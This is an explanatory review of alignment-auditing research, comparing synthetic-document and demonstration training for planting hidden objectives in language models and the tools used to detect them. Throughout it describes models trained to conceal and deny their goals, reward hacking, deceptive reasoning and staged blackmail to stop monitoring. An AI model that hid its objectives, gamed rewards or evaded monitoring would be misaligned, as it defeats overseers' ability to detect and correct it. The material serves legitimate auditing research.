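# Planting hidden objectives in language models: training on synthetic documents compared with training on demonstrations

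## The two ways of planting an objective, and the tools used to find it

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a language model's behavior and that the model does not disclose when asked. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text and are then trained further to act as assistants. Either stage could leave a model with a goal that its developers did not intend. Researchers call the search for such goals alignment auditing. A detector is any procedure that might reveal one, whether by watching how the model behaves, asking it, or reading the numbers its network computes while producing an answer.

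Methods for detecting hidden objectives are difficult to test on an ordinary model, because nobody knows whether it has one. If an auditor examines a commercial chatbot and finds nothing, the chatbot may have no hidden objective, or the auditor may have missed it. Researchers therefore plant an objective themselves, give the model to an auditor who does not know what it is, and compare the auditor's guess with what they planted. They call such a model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes these models as a key tool for evaluating techniques that read a network's internals.

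Researchers can plant an objective in a model by training it on invented documents that describe the objective, or on transcripts in which an assistant acts on it. These two routes may leave different traces. A detector that succeeds on a planted model could be detecting the objective or marks left by the training, and an objective that arose by accident in a commercial system might not carry such marks. The quantity of interest is the route effect, which is the difference in a detector's score between models that have the same objective at the same behavior strength and differ only in how researchers planted it. Behavior strength is how often a model acts on the objective when the occasion arises.

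### Objectives, habits, preferences and beliefs

Researchers use the word "objective" loosely. In the strict sense, a model has an objective if it pursues some outcome and changes its methods as circumstances change. A habit is a reaction to a trigger. A preference is a tendency to choose one option when several would work. A false belief is a mistaken belief about the world that shows in the model's answers but doesn't involve an aim.

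Two models can look identical in ordinary use even if one has an objective and the other only a habit. For example, suppose a model that slants its policy advice toward Russia is given good evidence that lifting a certain sanction would hurt Russia because a rival exporter would gain more. If its objective is to serve Russian interests, it should now argue for keeping the sanction, whereas if it has a habit of siding with familiar Russian positions, it would still recommend lifting it. Behavior strength does not distinguish the two cases because it measures only how often the slant appears.

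Most published model organisms contain a habit, a preference or a belief. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built three families of models: some with eight false beliefs about baking cakes, some that favor Italian dishes when food comes up, and some that mention submarines when the topic is military. They define every planted quirk as a trigger plus a reaction, which amounts to a habit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted fourteen behaviors, also mostly habits or preferences, such as flattering the user or growing peppier as a conversation goes on. A few of the descriptions name an aim, such as making the user emotionally attached to the model. The reward-model-sycophancy model, which was trained to please the automated graders used in chatbot training, comes closer to having an objective in the strict sense.

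A detector's high score for finding a submarine fixation is therefore weak evidence that it would find a goal the model pursues in varying ways. But simpler quirks have the practical advantage that a judge can decide much faster whether a reply mentions submarines than whether it serves a long-term aim.

One of the two routes began as a way of inserting beliefs, so belief needs its own definition. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) count a model as believing a fact if it behaves consistently with that fact across a wide range of contexts, though they add that it is uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Believe It or Not*, where a planted belief is deep to the extent that the model uses it in tasks only indirectly related to it,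 maintains it when challenged and after longer reasoning, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. By either standard, a model could believe that it favors Russia, in the sense that it reliably says so, without giving slanted advice.

### Training on documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) imitates pretraining, the stage in which models acquire most of their knowledge. Researchers generate thousands of invented texts that present what they want to plant as a fact about the model or the world, then continue training the model on those texts as if they were more pretraining data. Several later studies adapt the pipeline that Wang and colleagues described in April 2025, which extends earlier pipelines.

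The method starts from a "universe context", a detailed description of a fictional world in which the fact is true. The detail keeps the documents consistent. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, gravity follows an inverse cube law, and the description has to settle whether a year on Earth is still the same length, or the documents will contradict one another. A language model then extracts a list of key facts that sum up the belief. For each key fact, the model brainstorms types of document that might naturally mention it, expands each type into more specific ideas, and writes several documents for each idea. Finally, a model criticizes and rewrites every document, mainly to remove leftover placeholders and statements that contradict the fictional world.

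The branching turns a short brief into a large corpus. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers generated 75 document types for each key fact, 40 ideas for each type, and one to ten documents for each idea, so a single key fact yields 3,000 ideas and 3,000 to 30,000 documents. Wang and colleagues usually trained for one pass over about 40,000 documents in total.

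To plant a behavior instead of a belief about cakes or gravity, researchers train the model on documents about itself. Sheshadri and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 for a story in which researchers discover the behavior in PRISM-4, a model made by a fictitious company called Nexus Research, and for about ten key facts on how the behavior shows itself. Their instructions specified that PRISM-4 denies having the behavior in the story. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then wrote 40,000 documents for each behavior, describing fictional evaluations of PRISM-4. When the researchers later test the trained model, a short system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) identifies it as PRISM-4 but doesn't mention the behavior, so the model has to connect the name with what it read in training.

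Training then minimizes the next-token loss over the text. Write a document as a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, where a token is a word or a piece of one, and let $p_\theta$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the token that in fact comes next. The loss is

$$L_{\text{doc}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss falls whenever the model gives more probability to the actual next token, and every position counts equally. In a fictional audit report, the letterhead, the date and the sentence about PRISM-4's loyalties all contribute. The loss rewards predicting texts of this kind, including texts about PRISM-4, and has no term for what the model should do in conversation.

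Slocum and colleagues changed the training method by putting a short tag, excluded from the loss, before each invented document and mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages. They report that without these steps, the model brought up the planted fact too often when answering unrelated questions.

Document corpora also differ in how openly they describe the target. The AuditBench documents describe the behavior outright. Szablewski and colleagues used news articles, advertisements and résumés that convey the quirk indirectly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the generating model was instructed to avoid stating preferences directly and to include the belief that bears are the most beloved animals only as background knowledge. "Trained on documents" therefore covers a range of treatments, and a detector that looks for an explicit description of the goal has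 more to find in some of these corpora than in others.

### Training on demonstrations

The other way to plant an objective is to collect chat transcripts in which an assistant acts on it, and train the model to produce the assistant's replies. Several papers call this transcript distillation (TD) because the model learns to do without instructions what another model did with them.

Sheshadri and colleagues began with 3,000 invented scenarios for each behavior. Some should provoke it strongly, while others are borderline cases that help distinguish it from similar behaviors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each scenario into a plan with an opening message and three to five follow-up ideas, then played the user in a two-turn conversation. A "helpful-only" Claude Sonnet, a version without the usual refusal training, replied under a system prompt with instructions to be PRISM-4, show the behavior where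 relevant and never admit to it. Another 3,000 conversations on everyday topics show how a model with the behavior acts when nothing calls for it, bringing the total to 6,000 transcripts. Szablewski and colleagues used a simpler format of one prompt and one reply, and either generated the pairs or filtered them out of existing chat data.

The loss has the same form as before, with a restriction on where it applies. If $A$ is the set of positions that belong to the assistant's turns, then

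$$L_{\text{demo}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The user's words still stand to the right of the bar, so the model reads them and conditions on them, but it gains nothing by predicting them. A short conversation makes the difference plain. For a user's message $u$ and a reply $a$, the probability of the whole text splits by the chain rule:

$$-\log p_\theta(u, a) = -\log p_\theta(u) - \log p_\theta(a \mid u)$$

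Applying the document loss to this text would train both terms. Demonstration training keeps only the second. It trains the model to predict what PRISM-4 would reply to a given message, but not who writes to PRISM-4 or what they write about.

The two routes therefore differ in at least what the text contains and which part of it the loss covers. Either can be changed without the other. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only training on assistant replies, so when Wang and colleagues planted beliefs in OpenAI's models, they wrote a bare tag as the user's message and put the whole document in the assistant's reply. This combined the content of the document route with the loss of the demonstration route. Ordinary SDF and TD models differ in both respects, so comparing detectors on them cannot show which difference produced a gap in scores.

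Both methods commonly change the model through a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. The new matrix is $W + BA$. At rank 64, the setting in AuditBench, an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has about one million trainable numbers, compared with 67 million in full training.

### One preference planted by each route

AuditBench includes a behavior called Secret Loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The lines below are invented for illustration, in the manner of the two kinds of training data. A document might contain this sentence:

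> Reviewers compared 300 policy briefs written by PRISM-4 and found that its advice on sanctions consistently favored Russian interests, although the model denied any such leaning.

For the demonstration route, imagine a user who asks whether European governments should renew their sanctions on Russian energy. The assistant's reply might include this:

> A phased easing deserves serious thought, since the sanctions have raised household bills and given neither side much reason to negotiate.

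The document sentence names the model, the country and the subject on which the slant appears, and it mentions the denial. It contains no slanted advice, so someone who had read only this sentence would know that PRISM-4 favors Russia but would still have to work out what such advice looks like. The reply gives slanted advice without stating that the assistant has a preference, and by itself it is an opinion that an unbiased analyst might hold. The preference is a pattern across thousands of such replies, and a model can learn to continue the pattern without training on a sentence that describes it.

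As a result, the two loss functions train the model to expect different words. Suppose the model initially gives "Russian" a probability of 1 percent after "consistently favored". That token adds $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ to the sum in the document loss. If training raises the probability to 50 percent, it adds only about 0.7. In the transcript, "Russian" occurs in the user's question, whose tokens don't count toward the loss. Training on the transcript raises the probability of "easing" after "A phased", given a question about sanctions.

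The contrast is somewhat less sharp in real corpora. The key facts behind the AuditBench documents describe specific ways each behavior appears, and a fictional evaluation report may well quote a reply or two. Other documents mention the subject only in passing. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which reused part of the AuditBench material, reproduces the start of one such document, a letter to a customer who has disputed an invoice for PRISM-4's writing services.

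### Concealment training

A model that admits its objective when asked is a poor stand-in for one that hides it, so researchers often add a second stage that trains the model not to reveal its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues call this stage adversarial training. Researchers track its effect with the confession rate, the share of responses in which the model states its planted objective.

They first generated prompts designed to extract a confession, including direct questions, role-play and attempts to trick the model, and ran them on a model instructed to act as PRISM-4. A classifier picked out the replies that confessed, and another model rewrote those replies to remove only the admission. One version of the training uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the cleaned replies. The other uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate sets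 of good and bad examples. KTO treats the cleaned replies as good and the original confessions as bad, so it also lowers the probability of confessing.

In the second stage, the researchers train a new adapter while holding the first one fixed, then add the two together. Training a model only to deflect questions could weaken the behavior it is supposed to hide, so they also mix in 1,000 transcripts that show the behavior, whichever route they used in the first stage. Document-trained AuditBench models have therefore had some demonstration training too, and the comparison between the two routes is not purely one of documents against demonstrations.

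### The detectors

The auditor who uses a detector may be a person, but in larger studies it is usually an investigator agent, a language model that questions the target with a set of tools and then guesses the hidden objective. Szablewski and colleagues distinguish two ways of turning a tool's output into a score. In a blinded test, an investigator who does not know the quirk reads the output and writes a hypothesis, which a separate judge who knows the quirk then grades. In an unblinded test, the researchers skip the hypothesis and measure how much of the output relates to the quirk. The unblinded test is more lenient because it credits a tool for evidence that an investigator might not have recognized.

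Black-box detectors use only the model's inputs and outputs. The most basic is prompting, in which the auditor writes system prompts and user messages, follows up over several turns, and looks for the behavior or an admission. Petri, an open-source auditing agent, automates this by expanding short seed instructions into long conversations, which another model then scores.

To prefill an answer, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue from there. This works because a language model writes its reply one token at a time. After an opening such as "Secret goal description:", a confession is the natural continuation, so a model that would never start one on its own may still complete it.

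Chat models use markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. To sample the user's turn, the auditor supplies the marker that opens a user's message and lets the model write the message. Concealment training covers what the model writes as the assistant, so the model may reveal knowledge when writing as the user that it withholds as the assistant. Demonstration training puts no loss on the user's words, so a model given its objective this way must have learned any such knowledge indirectly.

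In raw text completion, the auditor supplies a fragment of text without chat formatting or speaker labels, and the model continues it. In one check, Sheshadri and colleagues used the single word "Dear", which could open a letter like the one about the disputed invoice. Researchers planted the behavior in document-trained models using this same format, and the samples may amount to new documents from the same fictional world. A good result could therefore reflect a match between the tool and the training format as much as a general ability to uncover goals.

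Prefilling, user-turn sampling and text completion also have scaffolded versions. In these, an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, with an optional hint from the investigator, and the tool returns each input with the target's output.

White-box detectors also use the network's internal state. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called its activation vector. Later layers use these vectors to compute the prediction, so the vectors may contain information that doesn't appear in the written reply.

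A steering vector is a direction in the space of a model's activations. To find one, the auditor runs the model on two contrasting texts, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, and subtracts one activation vector from the other. The auditor then adds a multiple of this difference to the activations at every token while the model writes, and compares the steered reply with an unsteered one. If the direction corresponds to honesty, the steered reply should be franker.

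A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that breaks an activation vector down into parts that a person can read. It rebuilds each vector as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Each feature has a short label for the kind of text that activates it. Sheshadri and colleagues used SAEs that the company Goodfire had trained on the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B model, so an auditor has to infer the planted behavior from features that the original model already had.

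The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation vector by a fixed matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activation vector $h_\ell$ of an intermediate layer $\ell$. The result, $\text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$, gives the predictions the model would make if it stopped at that layer. The auditor looks in these predictions for words that point to the objective and that later layers suppress. A variant called the Jacobian lens corrects for how representations change from layer to layer.

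An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activation vectors from a related model. The auditor gives it a vector, asks in plain English what the vector represents, and gets a sentence or two back. The answers vary between attempts, and Sheshadri and colleagues asked the same question five times at each token to collect a range of descriptions.

Model diffing compares the planted model with its base model, the model as it was before the planting. The auditor can compare the two sets of weights, the replies that the two models write, or their activations on the same text, in which case the object of study is the difference

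$$\Delta h_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{planted}} - h_\ell^{\text{base}}$$

Subtraction removes most of what the two models share and leaves what training changed, including changes unrelated to the objective. Other white-box tools can then be applied to the difference. A logit lens translates it into words, an oracle describes it, and steering with it exaggerates whatever the training added. Subtraction requires a copy of the base model, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier systems have no natural counterpart to serve as one.

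## Do documents implant an objective or only a description of one?

A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 could acquire the objective itself and steer policy advice toward Russian interests whenever it can. Or it could learn only that PRISM-4 is described as doing this, much as it learns that Sherlock Holmes plays the violin, and act the part when a prompt evokes the documents. Many tests give the same result in both cases, because a model that has learned only the description can still state PRISM-4's objective, and can write the slanted sanctions brief if it treats itself as PRISM-4.

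If training on documents only makes a model memorize a description of an objective, a detector that recovers the description has found memorized text. A goal acquired in ordinary training might not come with any such text.

### From a description to an action

The idea that a model might act on a description alone dates from the time of GPT-3 and the first LLaMA models, so the original numbers are now mostly of historical interest. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) worried that a model could read about a safety test in its training data and later use what it had read to pass the test. They called the underlying ability out-of-context reasoning, which means recalling facts from training and using them on a prompt that doesn't contain them.

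To measure this, the researchers invented seven chatbots and trained models on descriptions of them. They described one, Pangolin, as answering in German, but included no example of it doing so in the training data. They then gave the model a prompt that named Pangolin and asked an ordinary question in English, and counted the reply as correct if it was in German.

The method failed at first, when training used 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot. The largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6 percent, compared with 2 percent before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading. Replacing the copies with 300 different paraphrases raised the score to 17 percent. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", and a separate document said that the company Latent had released Pangolin. The best model scored 9 percent on this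 version.

Reciting the descriptions was much easier than acting on them. Even the smallest models learned to state a chatbot's task about as well as the test allowed, but they were poor at carrying it out. An auditor who asked these models what Pangolin does would have got the right answer, even though the models almost never behaved like Pangolin.

Before a model can act on a description, it also has to apply the description to itself. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. In AuditBench, the short system prompt makes this connection by introducing the model as PRISM-4.

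In early 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether descriptions could change safety-relevant behavior. Their paper, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which they present as preliminary, concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one set in a fictional world where Claude always hacks when it gets the chance and the other in a world where it never does. Neither set includes an example of a hack, and terms related to hacking are about equally common in both, so a difference between the resulting models should come from what the documents claim. The pro-hacking set was larger (150 million tokens against 92 million), but most of the change in behavior came within the first 59 million.

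The researchers took pretrained models of several sizes from an internal series, along with a separate Haiku model, and trained them on either pro-hacking or anti-hacking documents. They then tested the models on tasks such as writing a persuasive review of a phone, where hacking would mean exaggerating the phone's features. In the largest model of the series, the rate of hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after the pro-hacking documents or fell to 3.5 percent after the anti-hacking ones. In Haiku, it rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent or fell to 2.9 percent. Two of the other models were exceptions, as one did not hack more after the pro-hacking documents and one did not hack less after the anti-hacking ones.

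So descriptions alone can shift behavior in the direction they describe, but the effect here was small. The documents said that Claude will always hack when given the chance, and the model trained on them hacked about one time in eleven. The test prompt included several examples of honest work, which probably lowered the rate, but a model that had acquired hacking as an objective should have hacked far more often.

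The models' private reasoning also changed. The largest model reasoned about how to maximize its reward in 0.5 percent of cases before training, 7.3 percent after training on the pro-hacking documents and 2.2 percent after training on the anti-hacking ones. Some of the anti-hacking documents argue that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward, which would explain the increase. In the smallest model, the classifier often flagged passages in which the model had stopped thinking about the request and was only repeating facts from the documents, which shows that it had learned their content.

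### Questions, pressure and probes

A planted fact is easier to examine than a planted goal because anyone can work out its consequences. Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared training on synthetic documents with two other methods. One was a system prompt asserting the fact, the most convincing of 20 they wrote. The other was AlphaEdit, which changes the weights directly so that the model links a subject to a new object, for example "cake baking" to "450°F".

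The first test measured generality, using tasks where the fact is relevant but not mentioned. A model with the false belief that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. Document-trained and prompted models both used the false fact in their answers, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. The coding tasks looked nothing like the training documents, so the document-trained models had generalized the fact to some extent. Variety in the documents mattered, as it had for Pangolin.

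However, the prompted models had only a premise in the prompt, and working out its consequences was enough to pass. Passing this kind of test therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model has the objective.

When the researchers told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles, document-trained models barely changed their answers, while prompted models often gave up the false fact. The same happened in a four-turn debate against Claude Sonnet 4, which pointed out contradictions that the false fact caused. Document-trained models often argued back and cited details from the fictional world. Longer reasoning also made little difference. In one case Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, recalled that 350°F is the common advice and still answered 450°F.

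Training on documents was much less effective at implanting claims that contradict basic science or history. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as wrong when researchers asked it to find the error in a text that stated it. The model had retained the correct law as well as the false one, and which it used depended on how the request was worded. This behavior would be expected of a model that had learned what the documents said without believing it.

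Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by their activation vectors. In most cases it classed the planted fact as true and the original fact as false. But it did the same for prompted models, which had dropped the planted fact under pressure. So a model can pass this probe even if its belief doesn't last.

For a stricter test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts that they had not planted, and trained a probe to find any direction in activation space that separates false from true. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects at a time and tested it on the one left out. The probe detected most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about plausible events before it.

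The probe's successes may have come partly from how the documents were worded, so this white-box score could reflect wording as well as what the model believes. When the researchers decomposed the probe with a sparse autoencoder, they found features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The invented documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. The planted true facts should keep the probe from relying on artificiality alone, but a false story may need more expressions of surprise than a true one.

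Slocum and colleagues conclude that documents "often (but not always)" implant genuine beliefs. However, they tested isolated facts, such as an oven temperature, and left beliefs about values to future work. An objective is more like a value than an isolated fact, so their conclusion may not apply to objectives.

### What the model learns next

Another way to find out what the documents changed is to train the model further and see what it learns. Berglund and colleagues tried an early version of this. After the chatbot descriptions, they rewarded LLaMA-7B for its replies to a request for a film review, using the function

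$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{German}(y)$$

Here $y$ is the reply, the sentiment score lies between 0 and 1, and $\text{German}(y)$ is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. The request was in English, so a model had little reason to try German, and models that had not read about Pangolin never found the bonus. Their reward leveled off at 0.94. After 500 training steps, models that had read about Pangolin replied in German 88 percent of the time and earned 9.16. The description had led them to try German, and the reward then made it a habit that no longer depended on the description. Afterward, they tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

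In the reward-hacking study, later training mostly removed the effects. After a light round of training that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on pro-hacking documents tried to overwrite the functions that grade its code in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent without the documents. Hu and colleagues then used more realistic post-training, either supervised training on example dialogues or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The overwriting fell to zero or nearly zero. The increase in deception disappeared except in one variant, where 1.5 percent of cases still showed deceptive reasoning. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some were within the noise.

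A side experiment suggests that the documents can still influence a model after its behavior has returned to normal. The researchers trained models whose reward-seeking had fallen to very low levels after supervised training in a toy setting that accepted hacks. All of the models began to hack more, and those previously trained on the pro-hacking documents also reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

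In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) focused on later training. A model that learns to hack its reward can become misaligned in unrelated ways, for example by deceiving users, which is known as emergent misalignment. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell the model in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to hack but otherwise behaves much as before. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could deliver the same message in advance.

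Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weak spots. By the usual tests, the model came to believe this. It expressed the belief when asked, applied it in related tasks, and kept to it under adversarial prompts and in debate. It also rated examples of reward hacking more favorably than the original model did, including hacks of the kind it would later produce. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong test cases, where getting a high reward required cheating.

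The document-trained hackers also misbehaved in other respects, which they should not have done if the belief had worked as the inoculation prompt does. Each training run received a misalignment score averaged over ten measures. Eight were ratings of conversations that Petri conducted, and two were staged scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for a violation. Runs of the document-trained hackers scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the comparison hackers, and the document-trained hackers had the higher average on each of the ten measures. The paper calls the comparison models "prompted" reward hackers, which can mislead because their system prompt described the available hacks without excusing them.

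Part of the gap was there before the model learned to hack. On the monitoring scenario alone, document training raised the misalignment score from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny cannot fully explain this increase, and they note that critics consider this type of scenario unrealistic, so they repeated the analysis without it. In that analysis, the document-trained model's score rose from 0.298 before reinforcement learning to 0.432 after, while the original Llama's rose from 0.265 to 0.298. Learning to hack thus added about four times as much misalignment to the model trained on documents saying that hacking is fine. The difference is statistically significant, but it comes from comparing four runs with five, using one model and one training environment.

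Their explanation is that pretraining had already linked reward hacking with bad behavior and that the documents strengthened the link. This is plausible, since a text that defends hacking has to mention the case against it. Their sample document opens with a video of a boat-racing AI going in circles to collect points, a scene described as having "felt like a warning" at the time. They did not test the explanation directly. The misalignment comparison also lacks a model trained on invented documents about an unrelated subject, which would show how much harm comes from document training itself.

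In a second experiment, the documents worked as intended. About 19,000 documents described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. When a model trained on them later learned to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons for its moral judgments much more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone. The original model did not strongly associate hacking with consequentialism, so the documents could add that association without having to overcome an existing one.

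The belief that hacking is acceptable was thus shallow, in that the model stated and defended it, but the belief did not determine what the model became when it hacked. Most model organisms may be an easier case. PRISM-4, for example, is an invented name, so claims about it contradict nothing the model learned earlier. An objective that conflicts with the model's training as an assistant would be a harder case. The documents might then change what the model says about itself more than what it does, and Jose and Stastny give reason to doubt that the usual belief tests would reveal the difference.

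### Accepting the story and acting on it

A model can also accept the fictional world of the documents without behaving like the AI that they describe. The evidence comes from *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, which appeared in October 2026 and proposes a different way to plant a belief. Researchers usually train a finished chat model on the documents. The paper instead trains an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the model from before its chat training, and then adds the resulting change in weights to the finished model. It calls this grafting:

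$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \Delta_{\text{doc}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \Delta_{\text{doc}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

The right-hand side is the pretrained model plus the change from training on the documents plus the change from chat training. Grafting therefore approximates a model trained on the documents during pretraining and given chat training afterward, as long as the two changes do not interfere with each other.

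The researchers planted four AuditBench behaviors both by training on synthetic documents and by training on demonstrations. They measured belief as the probability a model assigns to the documents' invented entities being real. They measured behavior by having a judge answer six yes-or-no questions about each of the model's replies to 200 user requests. They also measured how decisively the model prefers one item to another across many pairs. All figures are averages over the four behaviors on a scale of 0 to 100, measured before any concealment training.

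| Model | Version | Belief in the invented entities | Behavior | Decisiveness of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Unmodified | 25.1 | 24.5 | 65.3 |
| | Documents on the chat model | 95.1 | 60.9 | 33.4 |
| | Grafted | 98.1 | 53.6 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Unmodified | 38.5 | 27.2 | 84.8 |
| | Documents on the chat model | 94.8 | 74.6 | 41.6 |
| | Grafted | 97.8 | 42.5 | 73.3 |

On Llama, grafting produced slightly more belief than ordinary document training but only about a third of the gain in behavior (15 points compared with 47). Documents can therefore convince a model of the whole story while leaving its behavior largely unchanged. These figures don't show that a model can believe it has an objective and ignore it, because the belief measure covers only whether the model thinks the company and its AI exist, not whether it thinks it has the quirk itself.

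Concealment training then narrowed the gap on Llama from 32 points to 2. The paper suggests that the transcripts mixed into this stage may have caused the change. If so, these demonstrations taught the model what the documents had not, and demonstrations may also explain some of the behavior of AuditBench's own document-trained models.

Ordinary document training also made the models more willing to believe in things that the documents never mention, which the paper calls reality drift. Qwen gave the Tyrell Corporation, the company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3 percent chance of being real before training and 53 percent afterward, compared with 18 percent in the grafted version. This weakens the evidence from belief questions, because a model's belief in the maker of PRISM-4 may partly reflect a greater willingness to believe in companies generally, rather than what it learned from the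 documents.

For one behavior, a concern for animal welfare, the researchers also carried out the sequence that grafting imitates, training a pretrained Qwen model on the documents and then doing their own chat training with 200,000 examples. The model scored 46 for behavior, compared with 29 for a control never trained on the documents and 66 for a model trained on them after chat training. The documents therefore had less than half as much effect when they came before chat training, as real pretraining data would. This suggests that model organisms made in the usual way may exaggerate how strongly documents about a model affect its behavior.

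The paper also grafted a change learned from transcripts of harmful medical or financial advice. Training on such transcripts normally makes a model broadly misaligned, but at ordinary strength the grafted change produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions in at most 0.13 percent of cases. The researchers had to multiply the weight change by 2.5 to 3 to reach rates of 12 to 16 percent, whereas the changes learned from documents had worked without amplification, though less strongly on Llama. The paper reports this mismatch only for chat-format data. One possible explanation is that demonstrations teach a model to adjust the conversational habits it already has, while documents add knowledge that a different checkpoint can also use.

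### A test in situations the documents never describe

Researchers can test whether a model has the objective or only knows a description of it by putting the model in a situation that the documents never describe but where the objective still favors one action. The model should choose that action if it has the objective, and otherwise do what an ordinary assistant would do, since the documents contain no answer for it to repeat.

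Suppose the documents describe PRISM-4 as showing loyalty to Russia when it gives advice on sanctions, energy and military alliances. A suitable test might ask the model to design a scoring formula for choosing a port for shipping grain, where one reasonable set of weights favors Russian ports. The request doesn't mention politics, and no document says what PRISM-4 does with scoring formulas. The researchers would first check the documents for anything similar, then run the test many times and compare the formula's weights with those the base model chooses. They should also run it without the name PRISM-4 in the system prompt, because the name alone can trigger recall of the documents.

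Testing the planted model on a new topic is not enough to show that it has the objective. Someone who has read a novel can guess how its hero would behave in a new scene, and the prompted models of Slocum and colleagues applied a false premise to distantly related estimates without believing it. A fair comparison therefore needs a role-player, which could be the base model with a summary of the documents in its prompt and an instruction to play PRISM-4. If the planted model does no better than the role-player in new situations, and abandons the behavior as easily when challenged, there is no reason to think it has learned more than a role.

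The situation should also look like ordinary use. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models sometimes misbehave in tests because they detect what researchers hope to see. Using probes and steering on one model's activations during such behavior, the team could not distinguish this sycophancy from real scheming. The same doubt applies especially to a document-trained AuditBench model, because it was trained on thousands of fictional evaluations in which investigators discover its quirk. If it recognizes a new situation as another evaluation, those documents would lead it to act out the quirk.

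A negative result would be less informative than a positive one, because a model might hold the objective but fail to recognize that a scoring formula serves it. The experiments on reward hacking come closest to this test so far, but they measured a general tendency and did not check each task against the documents. Anthropic's five reward-model biases were described in documents but never demonstrated in transcripts, so they allow a narrower check of whether a description leads to action at all. An auditor cannot infer whether a model was trained on documents or demonstrations from its ability to describe its habit, since some models trained only on demonstrations can also do this.

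## A case study: one model trained by both routes

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used both routes on a single model. They trained it on documents about mistakes that automated graders make in chatbot training, then used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit all but five of those mistakes. The model was trained on those five only through the documents. They then gave the model to four teams of auditors who did not know what it had learned.

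### How the researchers planted the objective

Developers often turn a language model into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second network, the reward model, learns to imitate human ratings and scores the assistant's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the assistant can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues wanted to plant a general form of this behavior, which they call reward-model sycophancy. A model with this objective does whatever it believes reward models rate highly, even when it knows users would not want it.

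The researchers invented 52 mistaken preferences, or biases, for reward models. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate, Python code with variable names in the wrong style, and health advice that doesn't suggest seeing a doctor. In the fictional world of the documents, a study from Oxford had discovered all the biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 522,670 documents set in this world, and the researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on them for one pass. On multiple-choice questions about the documents, the trained model gave the correct answers an average probability of 90 percent, compared with 42 percent for the original model.

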